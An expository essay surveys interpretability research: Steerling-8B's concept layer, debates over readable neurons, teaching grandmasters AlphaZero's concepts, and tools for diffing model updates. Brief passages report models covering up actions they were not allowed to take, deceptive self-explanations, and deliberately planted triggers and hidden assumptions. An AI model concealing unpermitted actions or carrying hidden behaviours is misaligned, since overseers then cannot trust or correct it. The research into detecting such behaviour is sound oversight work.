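Guide Labs, an AI company, applied the concept bottleneck at a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The company used AI to compile a library of 33,732 concepts and to label the training text with them. The concepts cover subjects from medicine to law, as well as qualities such as tone.

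Most of Steerling is an ordinary, unreadable transformer. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the transformer's result into three parts, so that the score for each possible token *y* is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \text{named}_y + \text{unnamed}_y + \text{residual}_y$$

The first part comes from the concepts in the library, the second comes from about 100,000 other concepts that the model learned without labels, and the residual is whatever is left over. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token, so a user could read the whole list.

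Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, which is a side channel, but the model lost so much ability that they put it back. They report that concepts account for 89% of the final version's output, measured by the size of the contributions. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size. The second column shows average scores on a partly different set of tests for versions that developers trained further to follow instructions.

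| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version scored about 6 points below the average of the other models, and its instruction-following version about 12 points below. The concept layer may explain these gaps, but so may training computation, since the other models had 2 to 16 times as much. However, these are small models from 2023 to 2025, and today's best language models are far ahead of all of them.

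For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small, constant amount regardless of scale. The evidence is suggestive but not precise. In one comparison, the fitted curves imply that with unlimited data and size, the loss would fall to 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, so the layer would eventually make the model better. More likely, the layer handicaps the smallest models, where it makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. This makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The layer's effect on performance at 8 billion parameters is therefore still uncertain.

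The concept names suit the labelled text fairly well. The researchers showed people lists of words that were unusually common in text labelled with a concept. In 55% of their responses, people said the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they said the words did not. Other participants rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. They gave the AI's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. These results don't rule out leakage, because Steerling's score for a concept may contain more information than its name suggests.

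Madsen and colleagues fixed the library of named concepts before training, so a retrained Steerling would have the same ones. The unnamed concepts are not fixed, so those in a new version might not match any in the old one. Even the named concepts can become less distinct. When the researchers trained Steerling to follow instructions, their measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, although they had trained the model to keep it low.

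A developer could run two versions of the model on the same text and subtract each concept's contributions, as with an additive model's curves. Suppose an update raises the score of the token "transfer" by 1.2 in a stroke patient's notes, making the model more likely to write it. If a named concept for emergency care accounts for 0.3 of the increase and unnamed concepts account for the other 0.9, the doctor can see the full increase but can understand the reason for only a quarter of it.

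## Whether people can understand models with millions or billions of parameters

Even in Steerling, people can read only the last step, and most language and image models have no readable step. Whether anyone can understand such a model depends on what "understand" means.

### Four kinds of understanding

The most demanding kind of understanding is simulatability, the ability to calculate a model's output by hand. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce a token, so a model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations. At one operation per second, a person would need about 500 years to calculate a single token.

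A person could also know what each part of the model does. She might be able to predict what the model will do in cases she hasn't seen. Or she might know enough to follow its advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

People can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. The Marvin players knew when to rely on Marvin but not how it worked. The people who saw all eight weights of an apartment-price model could have calculated the prices it predicted, but they were bad at guessing them.

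A doctor could follow one patient's path through a decision tree that asks 20 questions in a row. But such a tree can have more than a million endings, so she couldn't tell which kinds of patient an update had affected.

The answer also depends on who is trying to understand the model. The table gives rough answers for a large neural network.

| Kind of understanding | Researcher with software and several weeks | Doctor with a minute |
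|---|---|---|
| Calculating the output by hand | No | No |
| Knowing what the parts do | Approximately, for many single parts | No |
| Predicting new cases | For some kinds of case | For familiar kinds of case, from experience |
| Relying on the model well | Only with evidence about patients | Yes, if she has learned where it fails or someone has told her |

The readmission doctor mainly needs the last kind. The others help her only if they show her, or someone advising her, where the model makes mistakes.

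### The limits of memory and computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts do and how they interact. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that people should plan on the assumption that it will fail.

Some people doubt that anyone can understand the most advanced models, partly because of the models' size. Their weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

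Developers can often find simple rules that work for tables of hospital data, so the argument that simple rules are not enough is stronger for images and language. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

A short summary also has to leave things out. There are far more possible terabyte-sized models than paragraphs, so the same paragraph must describe many different models. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the omissions to be mostly unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and failures are often most dangerous. For example, "risk rises with age and previous admissions" could be true of both versions of the readmission model, so a doctor who read it would not learn that the new version makes mistakes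 on elderly patients.

A one-sentence warning about the patients a model gets wrong would be enough for a doctor, who doesn't need a summary of the whole model. Somebody else can work out what the warning should say.

Someone trying to understand a model may run into limits of computation. Suppose an analyst wants to find the smallest circuit that can do a task in a network with only 300 neurons. The network has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, possible sets of neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever search can skip most of them, but a simple example shows that the problem is hard in general.

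A network might raise an alarm if at least one of its detector neurons fires, with each detector firing for certain patients. An analyst has a list of patients who set off the alarm and wants the fewest detectors that would still raise it for all of them. With six patients on the list, detector A might fire for patients 1, 2 and 3, detector B for 4, 5 and 6, and three other detectors for two patients each. The smallest set that covers all six patients is then A and B.

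With thousands of patients and detectors, this is the set cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest groups that together include everyone. Set cover is NP-hard. If a method could always solve it quickly, that method could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which no such method is known. The same is true of any method that could always find the smallest circuit quickly.

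However, an analyst can usually use a circuit that is small but not the smallest. In the alarm example, she could repeatedly add the detector that covers the most remaining patients. With 1,000 patients, she would use at most about 7.5 times as many detectors as necessary. Real networks combine neurons in more complicated ways, so this guarantee may not hold for them. Still, Gao and colleagues found circuits with as few as 9 connections in their sparse models.

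Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. They found a group of neurons that seemed to be responsible for the task, but those neurons did worse when its format changed slightly. In 2021, other researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to another kind when they used a different set of texts.

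*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) is sympathetic to mechanistic interpretability but acknowledges that critics have questioned whether the field's goals are achievable, its methods are sound and its results are significant.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. This might help people predict the model's behaviour, though it would not show what each part does. Since they wrote in May 2025, the question of what single neurons do has reopened.

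### The earlier view of neurons

A neuron in a network combines its inputs into a single number, called its activation. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An analyst therefore can't read a network by labelling each neuron with one recognizable thing.

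The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with these pairs of activations:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

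To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. If only *b* is present, the check for *b* gives 1 and the checks for *a* and *c* each give −½, so these results identify *b* as the concept present. The scheme fails when all three are present, because their activations cancel out, so it suits concepts that rarely occur together.

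Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see −½ for both *b* and *c* and could not tell them apart. For this reason, many researchers trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts, and studied that instead of the neurons. Like other post-hoc explanations, the second model only approximates the network. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

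### The neuron debate of 2026

Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of that evidence.

The essay examines neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" because they can have different functions. In preliminary checks, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An earlier OpenAI project, which Cammarata started in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

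Cammarata thinks many neurons appear to detect unrelated things because what they detect expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might not understand how "iy" relates to a phrase that doesn't contain it.

The image networks provide a more direct test. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained. Smaller versions of the network did not mix unrelated things either. Their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

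The 90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the figure as a rough guide.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one use or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some mixed unrelated things. One neuron's main use involves Colorado, but it also has a rare second use involving tornadoes.

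Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe the neurons. Given a description, another AI model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a good result, but it would be less useful for monitoring a neuron in practice. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judging model is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 4,995 where it doesn't.

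In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity, token by token, with what the description predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They worked with Anthropic, whose earlier research had encouraged the move away from neurons. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. For both of these seemingly unrelated topics, the neuron contributes the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper).

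In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still have different meanings in different contexts, so an analyst who sees the "John" neuron fire has to look at other neurons to find out whether the text is about software or scripture.

Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could make sense of them, but she would have to read many to follow one answer.

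### From readable neurons to a readable model

These results weaken one argument that people can't understand large networks. If most neurons have functions that people can describe, an analyst can study the network directly, without first training a second model to untangle it. Size could still be an obstacle, because even a network made of understandable parts can have far too many of them for a person to study.

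inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the number of parts grows. This reply to the Goodfire researchers measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more.

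In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the remaining 7.8% is 320 neurons in each layer. A network with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons for each token. A person reading one neuron per second without a break would need more than three and a half hours for one token and about two weeks for an answer of 100 tokens. The reader would know what each neuron did, but not necessarily how the neurons had combined to produce the answer.

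Software can do much of this reading. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen partly from their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. A hospital could use similar tools to look for problems in a new version before doctors saw it.

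It is unclear whether the results hold for the most advanced models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work and expects at least some of the findings to carry over, but notes that AI companies use unpublished designs.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest research groups in the field, worked mainly toward a full understanding of how networks operate. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on uses that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey attributes the change to pressing needs and does not call full understanding impossible, but developers who need to investigate a model now are evidently proceeding without it.

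### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People might learn something from a network even if they can't interpret its parameters. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this on some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games and plays better than any person.

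The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activations along a continuation it preferred, *z*<sup>+</sup>, with those along a worse one, *z*<sup>−</sup>. They then searched for a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, such that at every step *t*

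$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly a concept is present in a position. A suitable *v* therefore represents a concept that is more present throughout the better plan, and that concept might be part of why AlphaZero prefers the plan. Other concepts are ones that the better plan avoids.

Many concepts found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system improve at similar positions. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.

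None of this produced a description in words. In one example, most players would use a rook to press an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers say the concept roughly involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

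They therefore taught the concepts by example. Four grandmasters, including current or former world champions, solved puzzles on their own, studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team's earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Their scores for finding AlphaZero's moves rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, an average of about 22.

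If the puzzles were divided evenly among the three stages, each test had only 12 to 16, and a gain of 6 points meant solving one more puzzle. All four players improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. The researchers taught all four, so there was no comparison group to show how much the players would have improved through practice alone. The preprint also describes a concept that one player did not learn.

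The experiment is still encouraging, because the grandmasters became better at predicting a network's choices without calculating anything or learning what its parts do. A hospital might similarly show doctors patient cases that illustrate what a new version of a model does differently. Most doctors would probably need more help than a world champion who has spent a lifetime recognizing patterns on a chessboard.

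Agreement with the model is also a better measure of success in a game than in medicine. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that a player who agrees with it more often is almost certainly playing better. But a doctor who learned to agree with every prediction of the updated readmission model would accept its mistakes about elderly patients too. Lessons for doctors would have to include cases where the model is wrong, and identifying those cases would require knowing what happened to the patients.

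Some of a network's concepts may be too unfamiliar to teach to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. For a concept present in half of all positions, 50% is no better than guessing. The deeper layers may use concepts that people have no names for, or represent familiar ones in a form the method could not detect.

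### Asking a model to explain itself

Schut and colleagues had to choose their examples in advance, and the players had to learn from those examples alone. A language model could adapt a lesson to each learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having language models use conversation to teach users about the models, so that users form a better mental model of the AI. A method counts as agentic interpretability if the model takes the initiative in helping the user, the conversation has several turns, and the model keeps track of what the user knows.

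After an update, for instance, the doctor might ask why her patient's predicted risk had fallen. If she had already shown she understood the role of earlier admissions, the model could skip that and ask her to guess the risk for two patients of different ages. A wrong guess would show what the model should explain next. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for developers, who could talk to a model trained on a project's full history, including its experiments, code changes and discussions.

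A model that teaches people how it works may describe itself incorrectly. Its explanation of a prediction is also an output, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the explanation matches the computation that produced the prediction. Users may not notice the error, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept wrong advice.

The model might also mislead people more systematically. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal relies on a cooperative model. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw a chance to learn from them while this lasted. The assumption of cooperation is now weaker, because Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

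Kim and colleagues recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high, because a conversation may miss important behaviour. They also suggest combining the two methods. Researchers could switch off a connection or strengthen a signal inside the model while asking it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give explanations that matched what the researchers could observe. This might help a specialist team, but a doctor would not have time to do it between patients.

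A doctor could check the lesson by testing herself. After talking to the model, she could predict its output for patients she hadn't discussed and compare her predictions with the real outputs. This works whether or not the model's explanations were sincere, but it takes many cases to rule out rare surprises. If she predicts *n* randomly chosen cases and gets them all right, she can be 95% confident only that her error rate is below about

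$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 60 correct predictions, she could still be wrong about the model's behaviour for up to 5% of patients. She would need about 300 to bring that down to 1%.

Researchers would find it hard to evaluate such teaching more generally. Each person's replies change what the model says next, so no two people receive the same explanation, and a result from one group may not apply to another. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some of the human learners, but still consider it essential to measure practical results, such as whether developers fix faults faster. They also want the model to write a summary at the end of a conversation for people to check and discuss. If the summary covered an update, a hospital could test its claims against past patients' records before passing the summary on.

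### Understanding without seeing inside

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that how well a model can help people understand something in the world, such as a disease, depends mostly on how much outside evidence connects the model to it. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". When link uncertainty is low, people can learn from a model without knowing its inner details, as long as they know broadly which features it relies on.

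In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and the other is meant to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding. The supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so the second network explains very little, however accurate it is, and seeing inside both networks would not remove this difference.

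This is a stricter standard than computational reliabilism. A reliabilist could accept the second network if it performed well enough, whereas Sullivan wants independent reasons to think the patterns it uses are real. Sullivan also requires more evidence when an error could do more harm. People have long used false theories linking faces to character to justify racism and other abuses, so Sullivan would demand especially strong evidence for a new theory of this kind.

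Other philosophers have argued that people don't need complete transparency. Sullivan cites Creel, who distinguishes several types of opacity and thinks existing explanation methods often reveal enough for researchers' purposes. Zednik argues that whether a model is a black box for someone depends on the question they are asking.

A well-known medical case shows both the strength and the limits of Sullivan's view. Researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a more readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals treated them in intensive care straight away, so sending them home could have killed them.

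The researchers concluded that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use. The pattern was explained by how the hospitals treated asthma, which inspecting either model could not have revealed, as Sullivan's view would predict. But people found the problem because they could read a rule that made no medical sense. With only the network, they might never have thought to ask about asthma.

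A doctor using the melanoma network also needs to know more than how the model is linked to the disease. Sullivan notes that the network is accurate only on white skin, because of bias in its training data. A dermatologist who knows this can avoid relying on it for other patients, even without knowing what its neurons do. But she could not have learned this from general knowledge about moles. Somebody had to examine the training data or test the network on different groups of patients.

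Sullivan accepts that the inside of a model can matter. People need to know what a model's patterns are before they can compare them with medical evidence, and an explanation method may describe those patterns wrongly. Sullivan therefore argues that the greater the risk from an error, the more transparent the model's inferences need to be.

This requirement applies again after every update. Suppose a retrained melanoma network starts to rely on the pen marks that doctors sometimes draw around suspicious moles. Its answers on existing photographs might barely change, but the evidence about how moles look would no longer support those answers, and the network could miss melanomas that nobody had marked. To notice this, the hospital would have to check again what the network responds to, for example by erasing the marks from a set of photographs and running the new version on them.

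## Explaining an update without an interpretable model

A hospital could keep the accuracy of a black box if doctors could understand what changed between two versions of it without understanding either version. Programmers already review updates this way. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that they use a "diff" tool to see the 50 lines that changed in a program, rather than reading a million lines of code from scratch.

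Hatherley doubts that post-hoc explanations can make updates to AI models understandable, because each explanation only approximates a single version of the model. Some methods avoid part of this problem by explaining the difference between two versions. But an accurate description of that difference is no use to a doctor if it leaves out the change that affects her patients.

### Small changes and large ones

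Developers often update a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a narrower set of examples. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) expect the resulting changes to be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning is more targeted and takes far less computation than the original training.

A popular kind of fine-tuning, LoRA, also limits the form of the change. In its simplest version, it adds to each weight matrix *W* the product of two lists of numbers:

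$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + b\,a^{\top}$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this can change all 16.8 million weights, but the 8,192 numbers in *a* and *b* describe the change completely.

A reader can't make sense of those numbers, though, and a small change to the weights can greatly change a model's behavior. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used updates of this kind to make a model bring up basketball whenever a message began with a secret code and answer normally otherwise.

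Retraining a model from scratch or changing its design may change almost everything inside it but leave most of its outputs the same. When the readmission model's accuracy rose from 95% to 98%, with two new errors in every 100 patients, only 7 predictions in 100 changed. Comparing outputs is therefore possible however the developer made the update.

### Rules for where two versions disagree

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a method that compares two versions of a yes-or-no classifier without looking inside them. It runs both versions on their training data and labels each case "agree" or "disagree" depending on whether their predictions match. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label. Each path that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule, such as "over 75 with at least two admissions".

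To test this, the researchers altered the later part of a dataset to imitate dataset shift, then trained an old version of the model on the first part and a new version on the whole dataset. Both versions were random forests with 100 trees, too complex for anyone to read. The table gives average results for electricity price data when each rule had to cover at least 1% of cases.

| Change to the later data | Share of disagreements the rules caught | Share of flagged cases that were real disagreements | Number of rules |
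|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in several features | 82% | 86% | 7.5 |
| Shuffled values | 51% | 57% | 30.3 |
| Small random errors | 25% | 52% | 2.0 |

The method worked well when the disagreements between the versions were close together, and badly when they were few or scattered. For the small random errors, the tree was right about 95% of cases, but only because the versions agreed on nearly all of them. Allowing rules that covered a single case raised the share of disagreements caught to just 39%, and left about 62 rules to read.

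The rules also don't show which version is right. A developer who knows the outcomes could fix this by changing the labels, giving a 1 only to patients the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This would train the tree to predict the new errors that lower the compatibility score. If those errors were mostly among elderly patients, the doctor could get a usable warning about a model she couldn't read. The developer would also need plenty of data, since new errors on 2% of patients give only 200 examples in 10,000 records.

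Rida and colleagues measured how short and how few the rules were, but left testing them with people to future work.

### Change lists for commercial AI services

Rules like these need columns such as age. Images and text have none, so a developer must first find which groups of cases an update affected. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does this for commercial AI services, whose customers often learn little about updates. Microsoft's notes for one update to its image service mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

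Their method starts with both versions' outputs on a labelled dataset. A neural network converts each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of similar items, called slices, on which the update had a similar effect. Software suggests a name for each slice, such as "people skiing", and a person checks examples and corrects the name. The finished ChangeList is a web page where users can search the slices, see how performance on each one changed and add their own slices.

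The researchers also summarize each update with two numbers. If *D* is the old version's loss on a case minus the new version's, the average of *D* is the overall improvement μ, and its standard deviation σ shows how uneven the improvement was. When each answer is simply right or wrong,

$$\sigma^2 = (\text{share of cases that became right or became wrong}) - \mu^2$$

For the readmission update, μ is 0.03 and σ is √(0.07 − 0.0009), or about 0.26. An equally accurate update with no new errors would have a σ of about 0.17. A hospital can take a high σ as a sign that an update deserves a closer look, but it can't tell from σ which patients to look at.

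Eyuboglu and colleagues made ChangeLists for six real updates, three to image-tagging services and three to language models. Google's image service improved on average between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photos fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper searching its archives. Across the three image services, the researchers found 63 significant declines on slices, 52 of them larger than 5 points.

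These lists were far from complete. The slices accounted for 16.7% of the variation in *D* for one image service, 12.4% for Google's and 5.3% for Microsoft's. Some of the rest may come from changes that follow no pattern, but some probably comes from slices the method missed. So a customer who finds nothing worrying in the list still can't tell whether the update is safe for her purposes.

Eight people who build or use AI services professionally (engineers, product managers, data scientists and open-source developers) watched a demonstration and gave their opinions in 45-minute interviews. Six thought that slices were a good way to communicate changes, and all eight said that a ChangeList could persuade them not to adopt an update. One doubted that providers would keep the old version available. None of the participants had to make decisions with the updated model.

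### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can also look for patterns in two versions' outputs and describe them in ordinary sentences. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave language models a table of cases with two classifiers' predictions and asked how the classifiers differed. The classifiers were logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks. The two in each pair were about equally accurate but disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases.

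To test a description, the researchers gave it to another language model, along with new cases and one classifier's predictions, and asked that model to work out the other classifier's predictions. For decision trees that predicted blood donation and disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the model using descriptions by Google's Gemini was right on 70% of the cases where the trees disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed.

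If the trees disagree on 22.5% of cases, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 80%, only slightly better than the 77.5% someone would get by ignoring the description and copying the first tree's predictions. In 1,000 cases, a reader of the description would correctly identify about 158 disagreements and wrongly expect disagreement in about 132 others.

The descriptions were much better when the language model could also read the trees' rules. The figures rose to 75% and 94%, and the number of false alarms in 1,000 cases would fall from about 132 to 47. Giving the language model the weights of logistic regressions or neural networks helped much less. Interpretable models may therefore make updates easier to explain even when software, rather than a person, reads the models. Doda and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions helped people.

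A language model's outputs are pieces of text, and there may be no single right answer. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing how two models' outputs differ. Both began with the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model processed the answers, a sparse autoencoder split the reader's internal activity into features, and the method picked the features that were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

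The researchers then checked each description against answers to 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, which was the share of prompts where the described behaviour appeared, and its accuracy, which was how often the behaviour, when it appeared, correctly identified the model. The two methods scored about the same on both measures, and language models rated their findings as about equally interesting. The simpler method gave broader descriptions. One was that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the matching description from the autoencoder method was that the new version made more use of the characters that draw the tables. A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

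Since both methods saw only the answers, the comparison doesn't settle whether it helps to look inside the two models. One test suggests it might. It used a version of Google's Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither method discovered this, though both correctly reported that the new version's answers were shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training. A hospital that read those reports would learn that the answers had changed in these ways, but not that the model now treated every patient as female.

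The assumption had hardly affected the answers to those prompts. More prompts can help when a behaviour is rare. If it appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the chance that it appears in none of *n* answers is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 answers, a developer who checks 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely, and a single appearance would not look like a pattern. The developer could write prompts that make the behaviour more likely, but would have to suspect it first.

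Developers can sometimes count what a model does instead of describing it. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares successive models that write software by issuing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 used an option to shorten test reports 22.7% of the time, and Opus 5 used it 99.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. These figures are precise and easy to check, but they don't show whether the newer models make different mistakes. The software that a model uses to issue commands also strongly affected how it read and edited code, so a change that a user sees might not come from the model.

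### Comparing features inside two models

A comparison of the models' internals might catch a hidden assumption that rarely affects the answers. For language models, a common tool is the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both versions. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the activations *a* inside each version as

$$a^{\text{old}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad a^{\text{new}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

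Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly feature *j* is present in a piece of text, and the two *d<sub>j</sub>* are the lists of numbers that represent the feature in each version. If a feature's list is close to zero in the old version but not in the new one, the update seems to have added that feature.

Features that seem to be new after an update often aren't. Dumas and colleagues compared the original version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with the version trained for chat. They used a crosscoder, a tool for finding which features two models share and which belong to only one. Their first crosscoder found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of these were present in both. Its training penalized the total strength of the features, which could push a feature's weights to zero for whichever version used it slightly less. The false results disappeared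 when the researchers instead limited how many features could be active. One of the remaining chat-only features responded to "The Eiffel Tower is in Texas" but not to the same sentence with "Paris" in place of "Texas".

They also measured how much the comparison left out. They ran the old version's activations through the later layers of the new version, which produced different outputs from the new version's own. When they added the change that the crosscoder had captured to these activations, 60% of the gap closed. But adding only the change it had missed also closed 60%, so it had missed a great deal. (The two effects overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.) A sparse autoencoder trained directly on *a*<sup>new</sup> − *a*<sup>old</sup> did better. The change it captured closed 88% of the gap, and the change it missed closed 30%.

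The 88% depended on using all the autoencoder's features. With only the features most specific to the chat version, the figure fell to between 40% and 60%. A person would also have to work out what each feature means, which this test does not measure.

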